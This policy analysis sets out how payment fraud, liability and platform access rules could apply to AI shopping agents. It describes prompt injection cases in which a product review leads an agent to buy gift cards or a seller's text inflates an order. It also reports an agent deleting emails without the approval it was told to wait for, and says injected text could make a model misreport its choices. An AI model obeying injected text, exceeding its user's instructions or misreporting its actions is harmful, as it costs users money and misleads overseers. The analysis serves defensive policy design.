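Classifying the results will be difficult. Delesalle and Davey describe a scam in which a text message, apparently from a bank or well-known shop, offers to refund a suspicious purchase. The victim follows a link and agrees to "receive funds", but is really approving a payment through a third-party provider. Banks can't always tell whether to record this as authorised or unauthorised. An injected order is at least as hard to classify and needs its own category, because Maya authorised the agent and the agent placed the order,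 but she never wanted the goods.

The comparison with deceived bank customers is also limited because statistics that rely on complaints will miss more fraud against agents than they miss in banking. Someone who has sent £785 to a criminal will usually find out and tell the bank, but Maya may not notice that five extra jars of coffee added £30 to her bill, or may assume that the agent made a mistake.

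### The context a bank receives with a payment

A bank usually knows the amount and the payee of a payment but not what the payment is for. Transaction Risk Indicators are optional fields in which a third-party provider can supply some of that context. Using the definitions in Open Banking Limited's *Transaction Risk Indicators (TRI) definitions and guidance* (2026), the fields for Maya's £60 grocery payment could look like this, with simplified names:

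```
purpose:               purchase of goods
context:               e-commerce checkout
contract_with_payee:   yes
payee_prefilled:       yes
payee_account_type:    business
merchant_category:     5411 (grocery stores)
delivery_address:      12 Mill Lane, Leeds
```

The provider can answer "yes" to the contract question only if it has a contract with the shop, directly or through a chain of resellers. It must also have checked the shop's identity, confirmed its account details and assessed the nature of its business. "Prefilled" means nobody, including Maya, can change the payee. If a criminal had persuaded her to move £5,000 to a "safe account", the fields would more likely show a transfer to a third party, no contract and a personal account. The bank could then hold the payment and call her.

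Open Banking Limited tested the indicators in a live pilot with selected banks and providers. Delesalle and Davey report that the indicators would be effective at identifying fraud and reducing false alarms, but give no figures. A separate pilot by Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, detected 40% more fraud on average, with five false alarms for every real fraud, according to *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud*. That pilot tested a different system, so its results don't show how well Open Banking Limited's indicators work.

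In most cases, providers don't have to send the indicators, and many don't. The bank also has to trust the provider's answers, although false answers would leave a record that a regulator could use.

The indicators would do little to catch an agent that has been tricked. None of them records whether software placed the order. The e-commerce code can cover both a payment the customer makes at a checkout and a recurring payment made while the customer is absent. The merchant category describes the shop's main business, so it would be the same for oat milk and a gift card bought from the same shop.

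### Signals and logs for agents

An access mandate could require agents to send a similar set of signals with each order. For the six jars of coffee, they might be:

| Signal | Value for the coffee order | What the platform could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who placed the order | The agent, with the customer absent | Compare fraud with and without a person present |
| Version of the agent | 41 | Check whether version 40 behaves differently |
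| Source of each choice | Coffee: Maya's list. Quantity: seller's description | Question a quantity that came from a seller |
| Departure from the list | Five more jars than requested | Mention it in Maya's notification |
| Warnings from the agent's text filter | None | Look for attacks that the filter misses |

The source of each choice is the most useful signal and the hardest to produce. An agent built like CaMeL, which labels every value with its origin, could supply it directly. An ordinary agent could report only that the seller's description was in the model's context when it chose six jars. Either way, the signals should come from the software around the model, because injected text could make the model falsely report that Maya had asked for six.

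The platform can also look for fraud in its own records, since it knows which descriptions and reviews it sent to each agent. Suppose 2,000 agents read a review containing a request for gift cards, and 60 of them then try to buy some, compared with one in 2,000 among other agents. The platform could remove the review and check every order from agents that had read it.

Maya's agent would be one of the 60, although the platform would refuse its request because her delegation excludes gift cards. A platform that counted only losses would miss that attempt, so platforms should also count refused requests, which can reveal an attack before it reaches a customer with looser limits.

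When something does go wrong, an investigator needs a fuller log than these signals. For each order, the agent provider should keep:

- the customer's instructions and the delegation in force
- the version of the agent and the tools it could use
- the text it read, with the source and time
- every action it attempted, and the result
- any filter warnings and confirmation requests
- the platform's order number, so that the two companies can match their records.

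A provider facing a claim would have a motive to edit the log. Its software can send the platform a digest of the log with each order, so that any later change would show. The digest doesn't prove that the original log was complete, but the platform can compare the log with its own record of the pages it sent.

### The privacy cost

A full log may contain more about Maya than her order history does. It could include her medicines, a message from her sister and the products she decided not to buy. Even the banking indicators reduce her privacy, because a delivery address shows her bank where she is sending a parcel, which may not be her home.

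The agent provider should therefore keep the detailed log, encrypted, only for as long as the customer can dispute the order. The platform would routinely receive only the signals and the digest. If Maya disputed the coffee order, the provider could release only the part of the log about coffee.

Platforms also have a commercial interest in this data. If the signals listed every page the agent had read, the platform would learn which rival shops Maya had compared and what they charged. The signals should give details only for text from the platform and use a general label, such as "another website", for everything else. A mandate should also bar the platform from using the signals for advertising, pricing or its own shopping assistant.

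Counting fraud without sharing personal data is harder when several companies are involved. Under the plan for the UK's fraud figures in Open Banking Limited's *Mitigating the risks of financial crime* (2023), only the victim's bank reports each case. If providers also reported cases, someone would need personal details to match the two sets of records and remove duplicates. Platforms and agent providers can avoid most of this problem by sharing a random order number that identifies the order without naming the customer.

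### Statistics to require from the first day

The UK plan is a good starting point. It asked banks for monthly totals of both fraudulent and successful payments, so that anyone analysing the data could calculate a rate. It separated stolen access from deception, and businesses from consumers. It also asked which provider had started each fraudulent payment. Open Banking Limited expected to publish a first report around the end of 2023, but it appeared a year later. A mandate should make reporting compulsory from the day access begins, and require platforms to publish at least these figures every six months:

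| Statistic | Breakdown |
|---|---|
| Orders placed, by number and value | Outside agents, the platform's own agent, and people shopping for themselves |
| Bad orders, by number and value before refunds | Stolen credentials, confused deputy, injected text, fraudulent seller, agent's mistake, unknown |
| The same two figures for each agent provider | Version of the agent, and whether it used the interface or the screen |
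| Requests that the platform refused | The limit or check that stopped them |
| Genuine orders that the platform delayed or blocked | The reason, and how long the customer waited |
| Time taken to discover a bad order | Whether the customer, the platform or the provider noticed |

The comparison with people shopping for themselves matters because every large shop has some fraud. Without that comparison, a platform could publish an alarming number of bad agent orders even if the agents' fraud rate was no higher than the platform's usual rate. Including the platform's own agent would show whether outside agents are more dangerous than that agent.

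Under the UK plan, banks count a fraud in the month they close the case, but divide by the payments made in that month. If agent orders doubled every three months and cases took three months to close, a platform using this method would publish half the true fraud rate. Platforms should instead count each bad order in the month the agent placed it, and revise the figures as cases close.

In the UK figures, a significant share of authorised push payment fraud is recorded as "unknown" or "other", which makes it harder to see which scams are growing. For fraud involving AI agents, an independent auditor could investigate a random sample of unexplained cases using the providers' logs.

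To find bad orders that nobody reports, the platform could ask a random selection of customers after delivery whether they had wanted everything in the order. It would need many replies, because if one order in 2,500 were bad, 100,000 replies would cover only about 40 bad orders. Some customers would also complain about items they had wanted when they ordered but no longer did, so someone would have to check the complaints against the logs.

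Figures for individual providers would be especially valuable. Delesalle and Davey found that some third-party providers had fraud rates well above average, with no pattern by size or type of product, so a regulator couldn't have guessed which ones. Some banks that focused on these providers say their fraud rates have started to fall. Regulators can see who the providers are, but the public reports don't name them.

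For agents, the public should also see each company's name alongside its fraud rate, because customers choose their own agent. The UK already publishes data on how individual payment firms handle authorised push payment fraud, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) credits that data with increasing transparency. Small providers need some protection from chance, because at open banking's 2025 rate a company with 6,000 payments would expect one fraud and could easily have none or three. A regulator could publish named rates only for companies with more than, say, 100,000 orders, and monitor smaller ones privately.

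A regulator could also use a new mandate to measure how much fraud the access itself causes, which can't be learned from open banking. Platforms would need to record their ordinary fraud for a year beforehand, then open the interface to a random half of their customers two months before the rest. The regulator would compare all fraud in the two halves, including fraud against people who never used an agent.

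A million customers in each half, ordering weekly, would place about eight million orders in eight weeks. At one bad order in 2,500, each half would have about 3,200 bad orders, and a gap of more than about 160 between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance if the cases were independent. But if only a tenth of the customers in the first half used agents, a gap of 160 would mean that the fraud rate among those customers had risen by about 50%, so the trial would not detect a much smaller rise. The regulator should choose the two halves, because a platform that wanted agents to look dangerous could put its most vulnerable customers in the first.

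## Deciding who pays for losses

Under open banking rules, when a customer never approved a payment, the bank refunds the money first and argues about blame afterwards. Customers have much less protection when a criminal deceives them into approving a payment. A tricked agent is more like a deceived customer than a stolen password, so the refund rule may not cover Maya.

### The bank refunds first

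The UK's version of PSD2, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. If she hasn't, her bank owes her a refund, even when a third-party provider started the payment.

Suppose a criminal breaks into a payment company's servers and uses Maya's recurring payment consent, which doesn't name a payee, to send £285 to a stranger. The rules work like this:

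1. Maya tells her bank as soon as she notices, and no later than 13 months after the payment.
2. The bank refunds her by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects her of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities.
3. The bank asks the payment company for the money.
4. The company has to prove that it authenticated and recorded its part of the payment correctly, and that no technical fault affected it.
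5. If the company was responsible, it must compensate the bank immediately, from its own funds or its insurance.

Maya might lose the first £35 (€50 in the EU) if the criminal used a lost or stolen card or login. She bears the whole loss only if the bank proves that she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

This order protects customers because they deal with one company that they already know and that can afford to pay. Maya may never have heard of the payment company, and she can't find out whose server failed. She gets her money back within days, even if the two companies argue for months.

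Banks object that they have to cover losses caused by companies they didn't choose and have no contract with. A provider with the minimum €50,000 of capital could repay only about 175 losses of €285. Its insurance is supposed to cover the rest, but an insurer can dispute a claim, and most of the evidence is on the provider's servers. The objection is weaker when the bank authenticated the customer, as in the standard UK process, because the bank ran the check that failed.

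### When the customer approved the payment

Customers mostly lose the right to a refund once they have consented, even if a criminal lied to get that consent. According to the EBA and ECB, customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, but only 38% of card fraud losses.

The shares differ a lot between countries. Banks and payment firms bore about 40% of transfer losses in Austria, but in most countries customers bore more than 80%. The EBA and ECB suggest that some firms may treat every payment that passed strong customer authentication as authorised. But under PSD2, a record of someone using the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

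That reading would seriously harm people who use agents. An agent that has followed injected instructions still sends a valid token and a valid signature, so a company that accepted those as proof of consent would reject every claim for losses from prompt injection.

### The UK's reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The sending firm pays the victim, usually within five business days, and then recovers half from the firm that received the money. As Freshfields explains, the duty applies even though a third party committed the fraud. Charging the receiving firm gives it a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

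The limit is £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it shortly before the rule took effect, after payment firms warned that a few large claims could ruin small companies.

A firm may deduct up to £100 from each claim. It can refuse to pay a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. It can't use the deduction or the negligence exception against someone whose vulnerability made them easier to deceive. The rule covers transfers between UK accounts, but not card payments, payments abroad or disputes with a genuine seller.

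In the rule's first nine months, firms returned about 88% of the money lost in claims it covered, according to the regulator. This moved losses from customers to firms, but it is less clear whether the rule has reduced losses from fraud overall. Regulation Tomorrow reported that payment fraud fell by £73 million following the scheme, yet losses from authorised push payment fraud rose in 2025. The two findings may cover different payments or periods.

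### The EU's planned regulation

Under the EU's Payment Services Regulation, a bank would have to refund a customer within 15 business days if a criminal posing as the bank tricked them into paying, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The customer would have to report the fraud to the police and tell the bank.

The European Parliament wanted to cover fraud by criminals who impersonated any relevant public or private body. Hogan Lovells' *COREPER approves Council of EU's amended PSD3 and PSR texts* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, did not propose that extension. The agreed text covers impersonation fraud only when the criminal poses as the bank.

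Banks would also be liable in some cases for failing in their new duties, such as checking that the payee's name matches the account number, according to Mondaq's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*. The final text also links refunds to a bank's failure to monitor transactions, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

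The deal that negotiators announced in November 2025 would require an online platform to compensate banks for refunding fraud victims if the platform left the fraudulent content up after someone reported it. This is especially relevant to shops, because a mandate could treat malicious reviews the same way.

None of this is law yet. A parliamentary committee backed the text on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Berryman reports that the committee's chair said in May she would recommend accepting the Council's version without amendments. The Regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be around November 2028 if it is published in January 2027. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) gives 27 months for the name check and its related liability rules, so those would apply from about May 2029.

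### The American dispute over authorised agents

In the United States, Regulation E protects customers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this to a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the customer allowed, so the customer bears the whole loss.

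A bank could argue that an AI agent is in the same position as the relative. In an opinion piece, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov warns that banks may not be liable for losses caused by a customer's authorised agent. He says this may also be true under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, and that liability could shift to the company behind the agent.

The customer has some good replies. Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank would answer that the agent provider is an organisation. The customer could then point out that the provider never received her card, only a token for one shop, which may not count as a means of access to her bank account.

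The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity could make things worse for customers. If an agent is merely the user's tool, the user arguably made the transfer, and Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone else started it. But the court was interpreting anti-hacking laws, so its reasoning doesn't decide a payments case.

Customers could also rely on the commentary's treatment of fraud, under which a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. A criminal who tricks an agent has arguably done much the same, but in the gift-card attack the criminal only influenced the software that held the token and never held it directly.

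Courts or regulators will have to decide who pays for losses. Senator Warner has urged the Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

### Who would refund Maya's £285

In the version of the gift-card attack that worked, Maya's delegation had no category limit, and her agent bought three £95 gift cards with her saved card. The first row below covers that case. In the other rows, her country or payment method is different.

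| Regime | Who would pay first | Who could recover the money | What someone would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK card payment | The card issuer | The issuer, from the platform's side in some cases | The issuer: that Maya consented | Unsettled |
| UK bank transfer, under the reimbursement rule | Maya's bank | Her bank, half from the platform's bank | Maya: that a criminal deceived her into paying | Probably no refund |
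| Planned EU Regulation | Her bank | Her bank, from a platform that had ignored a warning about the review | Maya: that the criminal posed as her bank, or that the bank failed in its own duties | Probably no refund |
| US debit card, under Regulation E | Her bank | Her bank, through a contract or a lawsuit | The bank: that the transfer was authorised | Unsettled |

For the UK card payment, the issuer would say that Maya saved her card with the platform and approved orders of up to £100. The law allows a customer to consent in advance to a series of payments, and to give that consent through the shop. Maya would reply that she consented only to groceries. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) identifies the open problem as an authorised agent that "produces an unauthorised outcome". Maya's position is weaker if the record doesn't include "groceries",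 which is another reason for a platform to store the category.

A less familiar refund right might help her more. When a shop initiates a card payment, the customer can claim the money back within eight weeks if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. The issuer has to consider her past spending, and £285 in a day is far above her usual £60 a week. But the issuer could answer that each £95 payment was within the limit she had set. If Berryman is right that an agent's purchase isn't merchant-initiated, she can't use this right.

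Paying by credit card would add little protection. UK law makes the card company share a shop's liability for a breach of contract, but only for items costing more than £100. Each gift card cost £95, and the platform delivered what the agent ordered.

The reimbursement rule fits even less well, because the criminal deceived the agent, not Maya, and her money went to a genuine shop. She could argue that the payment wasn't for the purpose she intended. If she won, her bank could pay her £185 after deducting £100, then charge part of the £185 to the platform's bank, which had done nothing wrong. Freshfields suggests that regulators might use this rule as a model for agents. Refunding the customer first would also suit agents, but splitting the cost equally between two banks would charge companies that never saw the review or controlled the agent.

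The criminal who wrote the review hadn't posed as anyone's bank, so under the EU text Maya would need to show a failure in her bank's monitoring. The bank would say that it saw three modest payments to a shop she uses every week.

She could also sue the agent provider. UK consumer law requires a company to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and the company can't exclude that duty in its terms. But she would have to prove that the agent's defences were inadequate, using logs that the provider holds, and few people would do that for £285.

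### What the draft AI AGENT Act offers a harmed user

The U.S. Senate's June draft bars agents from acting in ways that will cause reasonably foreseeable harm to the user or that go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. An agent must use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and it can't use customers' data for advertising. A company can't remove these duties through its terms of service. Senator Warner's office (2026) says an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards has to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning it must put that person's interests first, much as a lawyer or trustee must for a client.

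An agent that bought gift cards because of an instruction in a review would have gone against Maya's directions. But the draft mostly places these duties on the agent, which is software and owns nothing. The provider's duty is to maintain "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. Violations count against the provider in enforcement if they form "a pattern or practice", so one £285 loss might not be enough. The draft is inconsistent, because a separate clause that doesn't mention a pattern lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent has violated the duties.

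The duty of loyalty has a similar drafting problem. It forbids conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". If Maya's agent chose a more expensive shop because it paid a commission, the benefit would go to the agent's provider rather than to the software itself. The clause should name the provider and its business partners.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (*Designing Loyalty*, 2026) argue that the duty should fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They doubt that judges would create such a duty from existing law, because traditional agency law requires the customer to control the agent directly. They would also require companies to disclose commissions and other relationships that could influence an agent's choices, which would help with losses too small for a customer to notice.

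The FTC would enforce the draft. Users could complain to it, and it would count violations by the number of users affected when setting a fine. Penalties for breaking an FTC rule can exceed $50,000 per violation, so an attack that affected 5,200 customers could in theory lead to a fine of more than $260 million. That would make a provider take security seriously, but fines go to the government rather than to the affected customers.

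The draft contains no refund scheme and gives users no right to sue under the Act. They could still be compensated, because the draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, and existing law lets the agency ask a court to order refunds or damages. Maya would get her money that way only if the FTC chose to bring a case and won. The draft also leaves most state law in place, so she could still try a claim for negligence or breach of contract.

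The bill tells agencies to work on losses from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but the working group's task is to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government", and it should cover consumers too. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill as introduced doesn't divide losses among customers, sellers, platforms and providers, or settle when an agent's purchase legally binds its user. The firm gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and whose agent books a much more expensive room than expected.

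Congress has another model in a draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which includes sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to consumers and on a right to sue in federal court. A right to sue would help with large losses, but as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, lawsuits do less when the harm to each person is small and hard to see. A grocery customer harmed in this way needs a refund rule that works without a lawyer.

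### Harm that a refund can't repair

An access mandate that covers social networks and phones will also cause losses that have no price, so there is no sum to refund under payment law. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails even though she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

Deletion is easier to handle because a platform can make it reversible. The platform should keep anything an agent deletes for, say, 30 days and restore it free of charge. Only the user should be able to erase something immediately, with a confirmation the agent can't supply. The same rule could cover posts that an agent edits.

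A leaked message can't be taken back. PSD2 requires companies that read accounts to insure against liability for unauthorised access to the data, but it doesn't set compensation for customers. Data protection law in the UK and the EU lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss, but they have to prove that a company broke the law and that they suffered harm, which is a lot of work for one message.

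A mandate could set fixed payments instead. EU law already does this for air passengers, who can claim €250 to €600 for many cancelled flights without proving what the cancellation cost them. A similar scale for agents might set one amount for sending a private message to the wrong person and a larger one for publishing health or financial details. Any fixed payment would be too low for some victims, so victims should keep the right to sue for more. The provider should also have to tell the user what leaked and to whom, and ask the recipient to delete it.

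The victim may be someone other than the user. If Maya's agent leaked an email from her sister about an illness, the sister would suffer most of the harm. The draft Act's duty to avoid foreseeable harm protects only the user. A mandate should let anyone claim the fixed payment if an agent has exposed their private information.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies report serious agent incidents to the FTC, with shorter deadlines for more serious ones. Their definition covers unauthorised actions and major departures from a user's instructions, so it would include an agent wrongly deleting emails even when nobody lost money.

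### Platform, provider or shared fund

A mandate can place the final cost of a bad order on the platform, the agent provider or a fund that all of them pay into:

| Who pays | Can it prevent the loss? | Can it afford to pay? | Effect on small agent providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Partly. It enforces limits, removes malicious text and can cancel unspent gift cards, but it can't fix the agent | Usually, because access mandates apply to large platforms | Cheap for them, but the platform has a reason to keep them out |
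| Agent provider | Partly. It chooses the model and its defences, but can't remove a review from the shop | Sometimes. A new company may have very little money | The cost of insurance or capital could keep them out |
| Shared fund | Only indirectly, by charging companies with worse records more | Yes, if its income keeps up with losses | It protects them from a rare large loss, though careful companies may pay for careless ones |

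The platform should refund the customer first, as the bank does in open banking. The platform took the payment, Maya already has an account there, and it can check the order against her delegation. It should return her money by the end of the next business day after she reports the order, unless it has evidence that she is lying.

The platform would then recover the money from whoever was responsible. PSD2's test of proof isn't enough here, because Maya's agent provider could show that it authenticated the gift-card orders, that it recorded them correctly and that nothing had broken down, even though the agent bought the cards for a stranger. The provider should also have to prove, using the log it keeps for each order, that the order followed the customer's instructions.

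The final cost could fall like this:

| What went wrong | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The platform accepted an order outside the delegation | Platform |
| A criminal stole the agent's token and key from the provider | Agent provider |
| The agent obeyed a stranger's review, and the platform had no warning of it | Agent provider |
| The agent obeyed a review that the platform knew about and had left up | Half each |
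| The agent obeyed a seller's product description | The seller, or the agent provider if the seller can't pay |
| The customer approved that exact order on a screen the agent couldn't alter | Customer |
| Nobody can establish the cause | Half each |

Maya's provider would therefore repay the platform £285, or £142.50 if the platform had ignored a warning. If her delegation had excluded gift cards and the platform had sold them anyway, the platform would bear the whole loss. The platform could take the money for the six jars of coffee from the seller's next payout.

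A customer shouldn't lose a refund just because she used an agent. A mandate also shouldn't copy the UK's £100 deduction, which would reduce the refund on most grocery orders to nothing. But the rule shouldn't cover every purchase that disappoints her. If she asked for "good coffee" and dislikes what arrived, she can return it like any other shopper. The £70 hamper of chocolates is a harder case, and deciding it would require checking the log for anything she wrote that could reasonably have included it.

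A small provider could usually afford this. In the earlier example, a million customers had 13 million orders, of which 5,200 were bad. At the maximum of £100 each, the bad orders would cost £520,000, or 4p for every order placed. That figure depends on a guess about how common attacks are, so the real cost could be several times higher or lower.

The danger for a small company is a large loss in a single week. A provider with 10,000 customers would expect about 52 bad orders in 90 days, costing up to £5,200. But if a single attack fooled every customer's agent and used up each customer's £300, the provider would owe £3 million.

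A shared fund should cover that kind of loss. The provider could pay the first £1 per customer in each 90-day period, which here would be £10,000, about twice its expected losses. The fund would pay the rest, and would also repay the platform if the provider went bankrupt. That would answer the banks' complaint about covering the losses of companies they didn't choose. Providers would contribute according to their order volume and record, so a company with ten times the usual rate of bad orders couldn't pass the cost on to its competitors. The platform should contribute on the same terms for its own agent.

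Some customers will make false claims. Someone could buy gift cards through an agent, spend them, and then claim that a product review tricked the agent into buying them. The platform can check whether the agent received such a review and which account used the codes, but it has a financial incentive to reject claims. UK bank customers can take a dispute like this to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for them and can order the bank to pay. Online shoppers have no equivalent that every shop must accept, so a mandate would have to create one or extend the ombudsman's powers.

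## Judging a platform's refusals, fees and obstacles

A platform that has to refund bad orders has a good reason to turn away unsafe agents, but it may also have a commercial reason to turn away safe ones. If Maya's platform has its own shopping assistant, for example, it could lose sales to an outside agent that compares prices with other shops, however secure that agent is. Amazon was in this position when it tried to keep Comet out of its shop.

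A regulator can't dismiss the platform's warnings as self-interested, because the platform sees attacks that nobody else can. It knows which reviews contained injected text, how many agents read them and what those agents then tried to buy. In a 2025 decision on Apple, quoted in Wavesblog's *Biting into better interoperability* (2025), the European Commission said that a company that controls access "may have incentives to refuse, delay, or restrict" it, and knows far more about its own system than the companies asking to connect.

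### How banks obstructed access without refusing it

The access banks gave licensed providers often worked badly, though most banks didn't refuse it outright. Five of the nine largest UK banking groups missed the January 2018 deadline for at least part of their service, and the CMA gave them extra time. In August 2019, a month before the EU's technical standards took effect, the German regulator BaFin found that banks' interfaces still had defects, and it held off exempting any bank from the requirement to provide a fallback.

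Extra steps caused as much trouble as late or broken interfaces. Many customers who opened their bank's app with a fingerprint had to type a password into a web page when a third-party provider sent them to the bank. If one in ten of the remaining customers gives up at each of three unnecessary steps, the provider loses 27% of the people who wanted its service, even though the bank has refused nobody.

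In June 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion on which practices counted as obstacles. Most have a close equivalent for agents:

| What some banks did | The Authority's view | What a platform could do to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Made customers authenticate twice for one payment | An obstacle if the provider had sent all the payment details, unless the bank had a security reason such as suspected fraud | Ask for two approvals where its own agent needs one |
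| Made customers type a password although the bank's app accepted a fingerprint | An obstacle | Offer the easy login only to customers of its own agent |
| Made customers type in their account number | An obstacle | Make customers copy a long code from one app to another |
| Asked customers to confirm that they had really consented to the provider's service | An obstacle | Show repeated warnings about outside agents |
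| Made providers register with the bank first | An obstacle, unless secure communication required it | Demand its own approval on top of an agent's certificate |

The Authority didn't object to banks sending customers to the bank's own site to log in, which is a sensible way to protect passwords. It mostly asked whether the provider's customers had to do more than the bank's own customers for the same task. A regulator can apply that test without deciding how secure the login should be.

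Publishing the list didn't end the practices. In February 2021 the Authority told national regulators to set deadlines for banks to remove any remaining obstacles, and to fine banks that missed them or withdraw their exemptions from the fallback. The European Commission still found obstacles when it reviewed PSD2 in 2023, and proposed including a list of banned ones in the planned Payment Services Regulation. If that Regulation applies from late 2028, the list will take effect nine years after banks had to open their interfaces.

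A mandate for agents should include such a list from the start. Platforms will invent obstacles that aren't on it, so the mandate should also make them publish what share of the customers who start connecting an outside agent finish. If 90% of customers finish switching on the platform's own assistant but only 60% finish connecting a rival, the platform should have to explain the difference.

### Fees and the American data-access dispute

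A high enough fee can keep a rival out as effectively as a refusal. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, finalised a rule requiring banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with companies the customers had chosen. Banking groups sued the same day. Under new leadership, the CFPB told the court in May 2025 that the rule was unlawful, then announced in July that it would rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it.

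While the rule was in doubt, JPMorgan told Plaid and similar companies that it would start charging for data. Forbes reported that the proposed prices would have cost Plaid about $300 million a year, more than three quarters of its 2024 revenue. JPMorgan argued that these companies were overloading its systems. According to an internal memo that CNBC obtained, customers had initiated only 13% of the 1.89 billion data requests these companies sent the bank in June 2025.

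Banks can reasonably complain about background traffic, but they don't need a fee to solve the problem. The EU's standards let an account-reading company fetch data only four times a day when the customer isn't actively asking for it, unless the bank agrees to more. A similar limit would remove much of the background traffic and cost a small company nothing.

JPMorgan reached a deal with Plaid in September 2025. CNBC reported that by November the bank had agreements with the companies behind more than 95% of the data requests, at lower prices than it had first proposed. The companies didn't publish the prices, so outsiders can't compare them with the bank's costs.

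Fees can also harm security directly. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (Landis, Bietti and Park, 2025) describes terms under which Apple charged developers who distributed iPhone apps outside its store €0.50 for each user's first installation of the year, after the first million such installations. Updates counted as installations, so a developer could owe money for sending users a security fix, even though Apple justified its fees partly by the security services it provides.

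The U.S. Senate's June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let a platform charge for heavy use, in proportion to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access. An agent provider could ask the FTC to review the fee. "Risk" should come out of that list, because a platform could charge more by exaggerating the danger. The refund rules should cover the costs of bad orders instead, because under those rules a provider pays for losses that actually happen.

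The EU has been stricter about fees for AI assistants. Google must open the Android features for free, and the Commission has ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates whether Meta broke competition law, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidised by the many European companies that pay" and said it would appeal.

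Meta has a point about heavy users, because somebody has to pay for the servers. A shop could give each agent a free allowance based on how many pages customers open when they shop for themselves, then charge the measured cost of serving any pages beyond that. Even a small fee on every page would add up. Maya's agent reads 40 pages for each weekly order, so a penny a page would add 40p to the order, ten times the earlier per-order estimate for refunding all the bad orders.

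### Sorting security objections

Landis and colleagues reviewed EU competition cases in which the authorities had required companies to open digital products to others. They sort the companies' security objections into three kinds:

| Kind | The platform's argument | Example | What a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Connecting the systems safely means building something new, which may not work | Encrypted messages between WhatsApp and a rival app | Whether a safe design exists, and what it would cost |
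| Vetting | The system already runs outside software, but this software might be unsafe | iPhone apps from another company's store | How strictly the platform treats the outside software it already accepts |
| Hybrid | The platform must build a new connection and also choose who may use it | Rival payment apps using the iPhone's contactless chip | Both of the above, and whether the platform sells a competing product |

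Hybrid cases give a platform the most power to exclude rivals. A messaging app can still serve its own users if WhatsApp won't connect to it, but nobody could offer contactless payments on an iPhone as an alternative to Apple Pay until Apple opened the chip to other companies. Opening Android to AI assistants is also a hybrid case, because Google builds the connections, certifies assistants for the most valuable ones, and sells its own assistant, Gemini.

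Landis and colleagues report that UK banks raised hybrid objections to the 2017 open banking order and that it went ahead anyway. Open banking payments were later about as likely to be fraudulent as other bank transfers. This suggests that the banks' worst fears were wrong, although the safeguards they helped to build may partly explain that result.

Landis and colleagues ask four questions to test a company's objection to opening its system. Does opening the system conflict with the company's commercial interests? Does the security argument happen to favour those interests? What would the company have to change? What compromises between security and other goals does it already accept? An objection can serve the company's interests and still be right, so the last two questions usually determine whether it is justified.

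Google's objection to giving uncertified assistants a live feed from the microphone, camera and screen does well on this test. It deserves close scrutiny because accepting it would help Google's own assistant, Gemini. But the feed would be a large change from how Android normally works, which is to stop background apps from using the microphone or camera and to make the user approve screen recording. Google adopted those limits for ordinary apps long before the Commission ordered it to admit rival assistants. It is also asking for certification rather than a ban.

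Apple (2026) made a much weaker objection when it responded to the Commission's draft measures for Android in May. It argued that the maker of an operating system has a reason to protect users, whereas "third-party app developers do not share the same incentives". This is a vetting objection, and it identifies no particular technical danger. Phones already run software from a vast number of outside developers. Landis and colleagues point out that Apple lets people install Mac software from websites after a mostly automated check, so it accepts a very different compromise on its own computers.

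Apple's incentives haven't always favoured security either. For years its Messages app sent texts to Android phones without the encryption that protects messages between iPhones. Encrypting them would have made iPhone users safer but also removed a reason to buy an iPhone. Agent providers would have a strong incentive to protect customers if they had to pay for losses their agents caused.

### When the law allows a refusal

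PSD2 lets a bank deny a provider access to an account for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The bank must normally tell the customer, report the denial to its regulator immediately, and restore access once the reason no longer exists. The blocked American rule similarly required that a refusal relate to a specific risk and that the bank treat companies consistently. Under either test, a bank can't turn a company away just because it is new or unfamiliar.

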